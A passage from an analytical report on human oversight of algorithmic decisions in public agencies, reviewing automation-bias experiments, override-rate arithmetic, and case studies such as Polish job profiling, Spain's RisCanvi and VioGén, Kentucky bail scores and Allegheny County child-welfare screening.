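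Weber supplies a further objection, although he was writing about human officials. He denied that being indispensable gives a group power, since otherwise slaves would have held power wherever the economy relied on their labour. By the same reasoning, an agency's dependence on software doesn't by itself give the software power. Weber's example also casts doubt on the claim of Kulveit and colleagues that people have influence because institutions need their work. Slaves' work was needed, yet they had very little influence, so law, organisation and force must also matter a good deal. A government could use the law to keep trained reviewers and independent records long after it stopped needing them to process claims, though it would have to pay for them every year without any visible result.

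Automation may even give the head of an agency more control over what it does than Frederick had. His decrees failed because human administrators ignored them. If his administration had run on hand-coded rules, he could have ordered a change to the code, and the new rule would have applied to every case from then on. The head of an automated agency still needs an independent channel to see the results.

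## Experiments on how people judge a machine's advice

In the models so far, an official weighs a system's answer sensibly against what she knows. Experiments can test whether officials actually do this, because the researchers choose both the advice and the evidence against it. The results of the largest experiment with real civil servants look reassuring at first.

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes three survey experiments in the Netherlands, two with ordinary citizens and one with civil servants. Each participant played a member of a high school's board, which had to choose one of three teachers on trial contracts to let go. A table showed a short written evaluation of each teacher by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well she would perform. Half the participants read that a machine-learning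 algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. In fact the researchers had made up the scores, and they made sure that the teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation.

Earlier research on automation suggested that people would follow the score more often if they thought it came from an algorithm. They did not.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
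|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens could easily be chance. The two citizen studies together were large enough to detect a gap of about five percentage points, so a smaller one may exist. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. In every group, most people dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead.

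The civil servants took the survey in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory algorithm at the tax authority. When asked for an example of an algorithm in government, a third of them mentioned the scandal. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. The scandal therefore explains the civil servants' caution better than a general distrust of machines does.

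Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In the second and third studies, half the participants saw the low-scoring teacher under a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a Dutch one. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score against El Amrani and 8.6% followed it against a teacher with a Dutch name. This evidence is thin because the difference is statistically significant only on a test that counts differences in the predicted direction. The gap was 6.7 percentage points when the score came from consultants and 1 point when it came from the algorithm, although the study was too small to show that these two gaps differ. Even if people do follow advice selectively, the experiment gives little reason to think the algorithm causes it.

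The civil servants showed the opposite pattern, with 5.0% following the score against El Amrani and 8.3% following it against the Dutch-named teacher. The scandal may have made them more cautious. They may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, since a government-linked panel had invited them to the survey. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc prefer the first explanation but could not tell how long such an effect would last.

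### Overruling a score and catching an error

Between 88% and 95% of the participants overruled the score. Nobody can say how many of them were right, because the teachers were fictional and had no future performance to predict. The survey also told participants that the score had proved 95% accurate, so anyone who believed this had a good reason to trust the score of 4 over a personnel officer's impression. The experiment therefore shows which of two conflicting sources people preferred, but not whether they can spot a wrong output.

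The Dutch experiments also spared participants most of the work of finding contrary evidence. The evidence was in the same table as the score, and the two conflicted for every participant. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the bias. In the strong form, a person follows the machine's advice despite knowing of evidence against it. In the weak form, she never looks at the evidence, although it is easy to find. The Dutch experiments could hardly detect the weak form. In the maternity case, an official who would reject the refusal if she saw it beside the proof of parental leave may still sign it, because she has no reason to look for the proof.

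Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count automation bias only when people follow a machine more than they follow a human expert, so an official who signs whatever either one recommends would show no automation bias by their measure.

The participants had little experience of such systems either. Only 21% of the citizens who saw an algorithm's score knew that public bodies used algorithms, and all three surveys took place before chatbots became common at work. Each person made a single decision, so nobody could get used to a score that was usually right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it is too early to rule out undue deference, and expect that it could grow as officials work with systems that perform well.

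### When there is little else to go on

A more recent experiment produced nearly the opposite result. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 participants to shortlist three of five candidates for each of several jobs, with four minutes per job. All the candidates were men, and their names and club memberships signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. Some reproduced the racial preferences they had measured in language models, and others always favoured one group.

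Participants who received no recommendations, or balanced ones, chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time. They did so whether the bias matched common stereotypes about race and status or contradicted them, which is evidence against selective adherence. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could still be influenced by them in some conditions.

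About 10% of participants followed the advice in one experiment, and up to 90% did in the other. The tasks differ in many ways, but the most likely reason is the other information participants had. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation that plainly contradicted the score. Wilson, Sim and colleagues used work histories that a separate group of people had rated about equally good, so the recommendation broke a tie. This fits the theory of real authority, in which the better-informed party decides.

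It also means that following the AI was not clearly a mistake in any single case, since either of two equally good candidates is a defensible choice. The bias shows only when somebody adds up the choices by race. A front-line official who reads one file at a time can't see it, however careful she is, but the head of her agency could if anyone collected those figures.

#### Telling people that a tool discriminates

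The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the more direct approach of telling people about the bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Choosing between applicants on a few recorded facts resembles some public work, though the participants were not public officials.

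Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well. One group of professionals decided without advice. A second group had advice from a machine-learning tool that did not use gender or nationality. A third had advice from a tool that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told this group that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate.

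The warning made no measurable difference, since participants followed the discriminatory tool as often as the fair one. They followed neither closely. Even when a tool graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even this small influence changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair tool favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory tool favoured men. The fair tool did not remove bias by nationality.

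Gaudeul and colleagues describe the main pattern as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it would help. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either tool every time. They ignored useful advice, yet their decisions still reflected some of its discrimination. Frequent disagreement with a system is therefore poor evidence that officials are correcting its faults, because they may be disagreeing in the wrong cases.

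In its summary, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people like these professionals, whose pay depended on picking good performers and not on treating applicants fairly. A reviewer whose job was to find discrimination might do better. But many officials have targets for clearing cases, which puts them in a similar position to the professionals. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the tool, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

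#### Police officers and their own hunches

Experienced officials usually have a view before they see any advice. In *Just like I thought* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested how 124 Dutch police officers treat advice that conflicts with their own view. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and had to help close off the area. A mock AI system predicted the offender's escape route and recommended one of two places to go. The recommendation agreed with an officer's professional intuition in some cases but not in others.

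Across 294 decisions, officers trusted and followed the system when it agreed with them. Selten and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, or accepting information that supports what one already thinks. This bias offers some protection against a faulty system, because an officer will resist advice that looks wrong to her, but it doesn't protect against an error she would have made herself. For example, if the clerk in the maternity case also believes that parental leave counts as unemployment, she will think the program's refusal is correct.

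If officers always behaved this way, an agency that bought a system to correct its staff's prejudices would gain nothing, even if the system were perfectly fair. An officer choosing between two options who follows the advice only when she already agrees with it will make the same decision she would have made without it. Real officers presumably defer to the advice sometimes, especially when they have no strong hunch. In those cases they are more like the résumé screeners, who had no good reason to prefer one candidate and took the machine's suggestion.

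### Older experiments with pilots and risk scores

The best-known evidence for automation bias is over thirty years old and concerns much simpler software than current AI. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, although the cockpit instruments contradicted this advice. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots followed the advice, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

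Like the Dutch participants, these pilots had contrary evidence in front of them, but most of the pilots still followed the machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people in aviation had learned to trust automation from years of reliable service, while their own participants had little such experience. An engine fire also leaves less time to compare sources than a survey does. Both explanations imply that officials in a busy agency would be more likely to defer to a dependable system. However, the experiment involved an emergency, and most benefit decisions can wait while an official checks the facts by telephone.

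A later study by Mosier and colleagues distinguished errors of commission, acting on a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, failing to act because no prompt came. For example, a pilot makes an error of omission if no alarm sounds and he doesn't notice the aircraft drifting from its altitude. Experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Experience seems to help in other settings, though. In a 2023 study of mammogram reading cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions reduced radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience, but the less experienced were more likely to follow them.

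Most of the experiments in this section test errors of commission, because the participant always receives a score or a recommendation. Errors of omission may matter more in public agencies. When a system selects tax returns to audit or families to visit, it produces no output for the cases it passes over, so an official has nothing to reject. To find a case the system wrongly passed over, she would have to search files that nobody has told her to open.

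In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen studied the kind of risk score that US courts use when deciding whom to detain before trial. They showed members of the public details of arrested people and asked them to predict who would reoffend or fail to appear in court. Some also saw a score from an algorithm trained on past cases. These participants still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the algorithm's. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants also followed the score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

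The participants were not judges, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc object that neither this experiment nor similar ones compared the algorithm with a human adviser, so the bias might have been the same if a probation officer had supplied the number. They also note a 2019 experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which a similar score did not significantly change people's predictions, even when participants learned how accurate it was or earned money for being right. Experiments with risk scores from these years are also a poor guide to how people treat a language model that gives arguments for its advice in fluent prose. The finding most likely to last is that people are bad at judging how accurate a system is, because they need feedback to learn this and often don't get any.

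The results vary too much for a single rate of automation bias to mean much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but that its size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions.

### Better systems and less watchful people

When a system makes fewer mistakes, its overseer has fewer to catch, but she may also become worse at catching them. The economic theory in the previous section predicted this, because an overseer gains less from reading a file when the system is usually right.

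In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each. He gave some of them an AI's recommendations and varied how good these were. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. Those with the worse AI spent more time on each résumé, were less likely to accept the AI's recommendations automatically, and improved as they learned how to work with it. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

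This experiment is stronger evidence on lost effort than the Dutch surveys, because the recruiters did a version of their normal job and made many decisions in a row. But it is only one experiment in one occupation, and it compares two levels of AI quality over a short period. It therefore can't show that recruiters' accuracy keeps falling as systems approach perfection. Once a system is accurate enough, a recruiter who accepts all its recommendations would do very well.

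Reliance may also build up over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which people came to rely more on tools that gave direct answers than on tools that helped them think a problem through. When the tool later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If he is right, an agency that tests its staff in the first week after installing a system will overestimate how well they oversee it a year later.

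#### Why people miss rare errors

People can also miss a larger share of errors because errors are rare, even if they are trying hard. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They had got used to answering "no" and gave up searching sooner.

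Suppose that an official checks 10,000 outputs and misses errors at the same rates as the people in this experiment.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs | Share she misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

The most accurate system still gives the best result overall, with 30 errors instead of 160 or 350, but the official catches a smaller share of its mistakes. When the share of wrong outputs falls from 10% to 1%, the number that get past the official falls only to about a fifth. A wrongly refused claimant is then nearly twice as likely to have the refusal confirmed, so an agency can't assume that a check that worked on the old system will work as well on the new one.

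A small improvement in the machine's accuracy could even let more errors through. If the share of wrong outputs falls from 10% to 8%, the official starts with 800 errors instead of 1,000. If her miss rate then rises from 16% to more than 20%, she misses more than the 160 errors she missed before. The prevalence effect alone is probably too weak to cause this, judging by how gradually miss rates rose in the experiment, but it might be enough when combined with the loss of effort that Dell'Acqua found.

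The effect also distorts the figures that reach the head of the agency. In the same example, corrected errors fall from 840 to 70, a twelvefold drop, although the system has improved only tenfold. If she uses corrections to measure errors, she will think the system is better than it is.

These calculations use miss rates from people searching pictures, which is a different task from reading a benefit file. Some of the misses also happened because people pressed the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. But when Wolfe and colleagues later used more realistic luggage images, letting people correct their answers did not solve the problem. An official who reads each file for ten minutes is probably less prone to such misses than one who clicks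 "approve" every few seconds. Either official will still miss an error if nothing in the file contradicts the output, however common such errors are.

### Advice that comes with reasons

A score of 4 gives an official no reasons to check or dispute, but a language model can give reasons with its answer. Checking them might help her spot errors, but they might also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

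*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, as summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), tested the effects of several features of a model's answers separately. Explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Like the personnel officer's evaluation in the Dutch surveys, an inconsistency shows the reader evidence against the answer. An official can't count on seeing such evidence if the model writes a coherent explanation for an incorrect answer.

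Studies with police officers suggest the same, although they used predictive policing tools instead of chatbots. In the escape-route experiment by Selten and colleagues, adding a short explanation did not affect whether officers trusted a recommendation. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested written and visual explanations on retired police officers and members of the public. Combining both kinds of explanation raised the retired officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions.

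Explanations can still help. Spatola cites a Stanford University analysis that found they reduce over-reliance if checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and if people have something to gain from checking. In the maternity case, "refused because of eight months' unemployment from March to October" would meet the first condition, because the clerk could compare these dates with the claimant's leave in a few seconds, but three paragraphs on how the system weighs employment history would not. Whether the second condition is met depends on how the agency rewards its staff.

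### What these experiments leave out

The tasks took minutes or hours, but an official may use the same system for years. Over that time she could become more complacent, as Spatola's results suggest, or learn where the system goes wrong. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, only the recruiters whose AI made enough mistakes learned this.

None of the participants had a queue of claimants waiting. The résumé screeners had a time limit, but unfinished work did not carry over to the next day. A caseload would probably make people check less, and it complicates the question of blame. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made under an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias, because the person never had a fair chance to check. This seems right as a judgement about the official, but the result for the claimant is the same. An agency that blamed automation bias for such errors would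 train its staff when it ought to hire more.

The participants also had no manager. A real official may have to defend an override to her manager but not an approval, which would push her towards the system's answer. If she had to justify approvals as well, she might check more carefully than any survey respondent, so having a manager could weaken or strengthen her oversight. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed did not want to challenge their employer's guidelines, which suggests that the manager's own attitude to the system would matter a good deal.

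Several of the experiments could count mistakes only because the researchers knew which engine was on fire, which defendants had reoffended, or which pictures contained a tool. In a benefits office, nobody may know the right answer until a tribunal decides it months later, and in many cases nobody ever finds out. The official's task is therefore harder than the participants', since she can't learn from her errors. The agency also can't measure its own miss rate from its records alone.

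Another gap in the evidence on language models is that none of the experiments described here showed serving officials a model's advice, real or simulated. The officials saw scores or mock recommendations instead. A caseworker who has read hundreds of a model's summaries may treat the next one quite differently from how a volunteer treats their first.

There is even less evidence about senior officials. The school board members could compare the advice with the evaluations, the pilots with their instruments, and the recruiters with the résumés. An agency head who receives a monthly report has no such material in front of her. Nobody in these experiments had to judge whether a report was complete or decide whether to ask for the cases behind it. A researcher could test this fairly cheaply by giving managers a year of reports from a simulated agency, omitting a known fault from some of them,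 and recording who asks to see the files.

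## Override records and interviews from agencies that use these systems

Agencies can provide evidence that experiments can't, because their staff use the same system for years and have real claimants waiting. Some systems log every override. People often cite the override rate, the share of outputs that officials override, as a measure of oversight, but a low rate can result from either a good system or poor checking.

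### What a 5% override rate can hide

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong, and officials override 50 of the 1,000. Because the decisions are yes-or-no, each override either corrects an error or creates one.

| Overrides that hit an error | Errors fixed | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| About 5 (chosen at random) | 5 | 45 | 140 |

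The override rate is 5% in every row. In the last row, the agency would have made fewer mistakes if its officials had approved everything.

Overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of the overridden outputs were wrong. That threshold becomes harder to meet as the system improves. When 10% of outputs are wrong, officials break even only if the outputs they override are five times as likely to be wrong as outputs picked at random. When 1% are wrong, the overridden outputs must be fifty times as likely to be wrong.

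The halfway mark assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm, but they often don't. If leaving a woman in danger without protection is ten times as bad as protecting someone who didn't need it, a police officer should add protection whenever the chance that it is needed is greater than 1 in 11. Many of the officer's overrides would then look like mistakes in a simple count of right and wrong decisions.

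A low override rate can prove that errors remain if the agency knows from an independent source how many outputs were wrong. If 100 were wrong and officials overrode only 50, at least 50 errors are still uncorrected. A high rate doesn't prove that the errors were fixed, because officials may have overridden correct outputs. To find out whether officials overrode the right cases, the agency would have to check a sample of the outputs they changed and a sample of those they left alone.

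### Polish job centres

Poland's labour ministry counted overrides of a hand-coded program that job centres used from 2014 to 2019. The program used 24 questions to sort unemployed people into three profiles. It took eight answers from existing records, and a counsellor chose the other sixteen from lists during an interview. Each answer earned points, and the totals determined the profile. About a third of people were assigned to the lowest profile, which shut them out of most training and employment programmes.

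Counsellors could change the profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to early ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska). *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts corrections at below 4%, so the 0.58% figure may not describe all five years. Counsellors knew about the option, since 49.3% of them had used it at least once.

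It is hard to say how many profiles were wrong. The law required a profile to suit the person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found from internal documents that the ministry had tuned the formula to hit quotas. It first aimed for 20% of people in the top profile, 60% in the middle and 20% in the lowest. It later changed these targets to 15%, 70% and 15% without telling the public, and estimated that the change would affect more than 10% of unemployed people. One recalibration could therefore reclassify many times more people than counsellors' overrides did. Counsellors who never saw the formula could not have known about the change or objected to it.

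Counsellors had more influence over single cases than the log shows, because they controlled the answers. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that for a homeless client she ticked "too much competition" if the only problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if it was personal hygiene. Counsellors could also make sure that the client ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. None of this counts as an override, although it could change the result just as much.

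So the counsellors kept some real authority, but nobody could check how they used it. The ministry advised them to hide the list of answers from clients, who might otherwise game the test. Clients could not see which box the counsellor had ticked and had no formal appeal against the profile. The ministry's handbook also allowed counsellors to change a profile when they sensed a mismatch between a client's attitude and answers. The override is therefore partly a check on the client, and a counsellor can use it often without ever questioning the program.

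Poland abolished the system in 2019, mainly because of pressure from outside the job centres. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court to obtain the questions and scoring rules. The national audit office found that profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, and the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified which personal data the tool could use. By then many job centres were also dissatisfied, though the low override rate did not show it. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of them had told a government evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed.

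### Two Spanish tools and the figure of 95%

Two Spanish risk tools use fixed statistical formulas. Officials reportedly accept their results 95% of the time, but for both tools that figure is weaker evidence than it sounds.

In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, harm himself or break the terms of a temporary release. They interview him every six months and enter either 10 or 43 risk factors, and the program returns low, medium or high risk. About 100 of its 750 users are "validators", who decide whether that level fits the data. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, as saying that the result matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more". This figure comes from an interview rather than a published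 log, and it doesn't show whether the validators formed their own view before they saw the result.

According to an official report from 2014, RisCanvi rated 77% of the inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. A later analysis of the same data found that 82% of the inmates it rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. Together these figures imply that about 11% of the inmates reoffended. Among 1,000 such inmates, RisCanvi would flag about 85 of the 110 who reoffended, miss the other 25, and flag about 380 who did not reoffend. More than 400 forecasts would therefore be wrong, but validators who disagree 5% of the time would change only 50.

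The comparison shows that 95% agreement doesn't mean the tool is right 95% of the time. Still, it would be unfair to call the other 350 or more a failure of oversight. Nobody could have known in advance which inmates would reoffend, and a medium rating is a warning, which can be reasonable even if the inmate doesn't reoffend. The prison service has also adjusted the cut-offs since 2014 to reduce false alarms.

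Catalonia has kept RisCanvi. Camps confirmed that nobody outside had audited it in its first eleven years. Since then Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, has reverse-engineered it for *Automating (In)Justice*, and the justice department commissioned an external audit in 2023. According to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*, the department's audit described the tool's predictive capacity as "robust", while two academics have proposed changing what counts as a risk factor. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi, considers it about as accurate as human experts and somewhat more lenient. If officials would be stricter on their own, their near-total agreement with the tool suggests that the score changes some of their decisions, which in this case might be for the better.

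#### Police risk scores for domestic violence

VioGén, which Spanish police have used since 2007, estimates the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner will suffer it again. The risk level determines her protection, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button and intensive surveillance. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites officials who said that police accept the scores about 95% of the time. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* gives the same figure, and Sanz Gallardo's *AI that suggests solutions* (2026) takes it from Eticas. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the figure to a 2014 study, so all of these reports may be repeating the result of that one study.

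AlgorithmWatch says officers can raise a score by hand if they see a higher risk. If they only raise scores, their overrides can catch women whose risk the formula underrates, which is a more dangerous mistake than overrating it. Current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. Of the 98 victims whose cases were judicially reviewed, the system had scored 55 as being at negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, which appears to confuse the number of cases reviewed with the total.

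If most women are in the two lowest risk groups, many killings will come from those groups even under a good ranking, so these deaths don't prove that VioGén ranks women badly. They also don't show whether an officer reading the file could have judged the risk more accurately. Among all women assessed, 8% of those rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. Officers therefore had good reason to keep looking for danger after a low score, and it would help to know how many of the scores they raised belonged to women who later reported further harm.

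Spain's interior ministry reformed the system in 2025. According to Sanz Gallardo, VioGén 2 drops the "no risk" category, requires police to record context and qualitative detail in interviews, and adds personal protection plans. She presents the changes as an attempt to restore officers' judgement. Counting how often officers now change the score, and in which direction, would be a simple way to check whether they worked.

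Some agencies rely on human review but don't publish how often staff override the system. The US Department of Homeland Security keeps several AI tools out of its "high-impact" class, which carries extra safeguards, because it says staff don't fully rely on the output. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) objects that the output still influences what staff do next. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, makes this argument without data on decisions. Her best example is a border surveillance tower that uses image recognition to detect people and alert agents. Even a complete log of the alerts that agents dismissed would omit everyone the tower failed to flag.

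### Judges who often disagree

American judges don't always defer to a risk score. Many US courts use a points formula, based mostly on a defendant's age and criminal record, to estimate whether he will miss his court date or commit a crime before trial. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider such a score and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson examined the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released without money bail. About 29% were, so judges rejected at least two-thirds of the recommendations to release. The law changed judges' decisions at first, but the judges drifted back towards their old habits.

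Kentucky's judges often overrode risk-score recommendations, which is usually read as a sign that officials have a great deal of control. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that they were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. Their freedom to disagree brought back some of the inequality that a common default might have reduced.

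*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, came closest to filling in the table at the start of this section. It examined whether judges' overrides beat an algorithm's recommendations in bail decisions in a large US city. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the study compared judges who received similar cases. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

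The court's average override rate would not show this difference. The difference also suggests that an agency could gain more by finding out which officials override well than by encouraging all of them to override more often.

Kentucky switched in 2013 to a risk-assessment formula called the Public Safety Assessment, which New Jersey adopted for its bail reform in 2017. In 2020, however, the Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that had promoted risk scores, withdrew its support because of concerns about racial bias. That same year, Californians voted down a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments.

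### Child welfare screeners who noticed

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably do what oversight policies ask of them. Records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, suggest otherwise.

When somebody calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from 1 to 20 from a statistical model trained on county records. The score estimates the risk of serious later involvement with child protection, such as removal from home. The highest scores trigger an investigation by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

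After the launch, a technical fault caused some of the model's inputs to be miscalculated, so screeners unknowingly saw some scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they report that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when disagreeing required a supervisor's approval.

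This is unusually good evidence about oversight because the screeners were doing their normal job, nobody had planned the errors, and the researchers could compare each faulty score with a corrected one. But the corrected scores are also forecasts, so the study can't show that the screeners made the right decision for each child. The screeners also followed some of the wrong scores, and they may not have noticed that any were wrong. A screener who relied mainly on her own information would tend to agree with accurate scores and disagree with inaccurate ones without checking whether the model was wrong. The screeners didn't ignore the tool entirely, though, because their decisions changed when the county introduced it.

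It matters to the agency whether a screener spotted a fault in the system or reached a sound decision independently, even though it makes little difference to the child. Screeners who disagree with the system in scattered cases may protect individual families without anyone reporting the fault.

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues then asked how the screeners' discretion affected racial disparities. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) covers four years of decisions and includes interviews with screeners. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm couldn't take into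 account.

The 20-point gap is hypothetical because the county never let the algorithm decide alone, which is why county officials objected to the comparison. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were more accurate, and the results on accuracy were less clear. But discretion narrowed the racial gap in this county, while in Kentucky it seems to have widened it, so we can't assume that human judgement will always correct a biased algorithm or always add bias.

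#### What the screeners had

The score did not take account of the allegation in the call, so a father's old criminal record might raise the score even if the caller was complaining about an untidy garden. The screener had heard the allegation, could question the caller, and could look up the family's history in the county's records. In terms of the theory of real authority, she had information that the score left out.

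Other officials in this section also had some information of their own, since Polish counsellors met their clients and Spanish police interview the women. But the counsellors had only a few minutes and had to fit what they heard into the program's categories. The Allegheny screeners also had experience making these decisions without a score, as they had done until 2016. They could explain their reasons to supervisors, and they routinely disagreed with the score, about a third of the time according to a 2022 Associated Press report on the research.

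Nobody has separated these advantages experimentally, so it isn't certain which ones the screeners needed. Evidence from the better bail judges suggests that private information is the most important. If so, the benefit could shrink as agencies feed more of the case into the system, because officials will then have less information that the system lacks.

The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether the county's tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

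### Why staff let outputs stand

Override logs don't record why an official left an output alone. Interviews, workshops and training manuals give some reasons, although people may describe their own motives inaccurately.

Lack of time is the most obvious constraint on oversight. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, twelve people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check how a language model had graded 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred strategies like concentrating on borderline grades or learning where the AI was weak. Some also liked to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though this is a poor way to find errors. The participants were volunteers with no caseload, so a busy official would probably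 be more frustrated.

Polish counsellors worked at a similar pace. The average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes at most, which leaves no more than 15 seconds for each of the sixteen questions. There was one counsellor for every 234 unemployed people. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some questions. An official who has had so little time to learn the facts can hardly tell whether the program's answer is wrong.

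#### Having to explain only disagreement

Many systems also make disagreement more work than agreement. The Guardian reported in November 2024 on training manuals for the UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool, which recommends which cases officials should act on. The campaign group Privacy International had obtained the manuals. An official who rejects a recommendation has to write an explanation and tick boxes for the reasons, but can accept one by clicking a button, without explanation. The Home Office says the tool follows rules and does not learn from data, and that a human remains responsible for each decision. The manuals can't show how often officials reject its recommendations, so the effect of this design is unknown.

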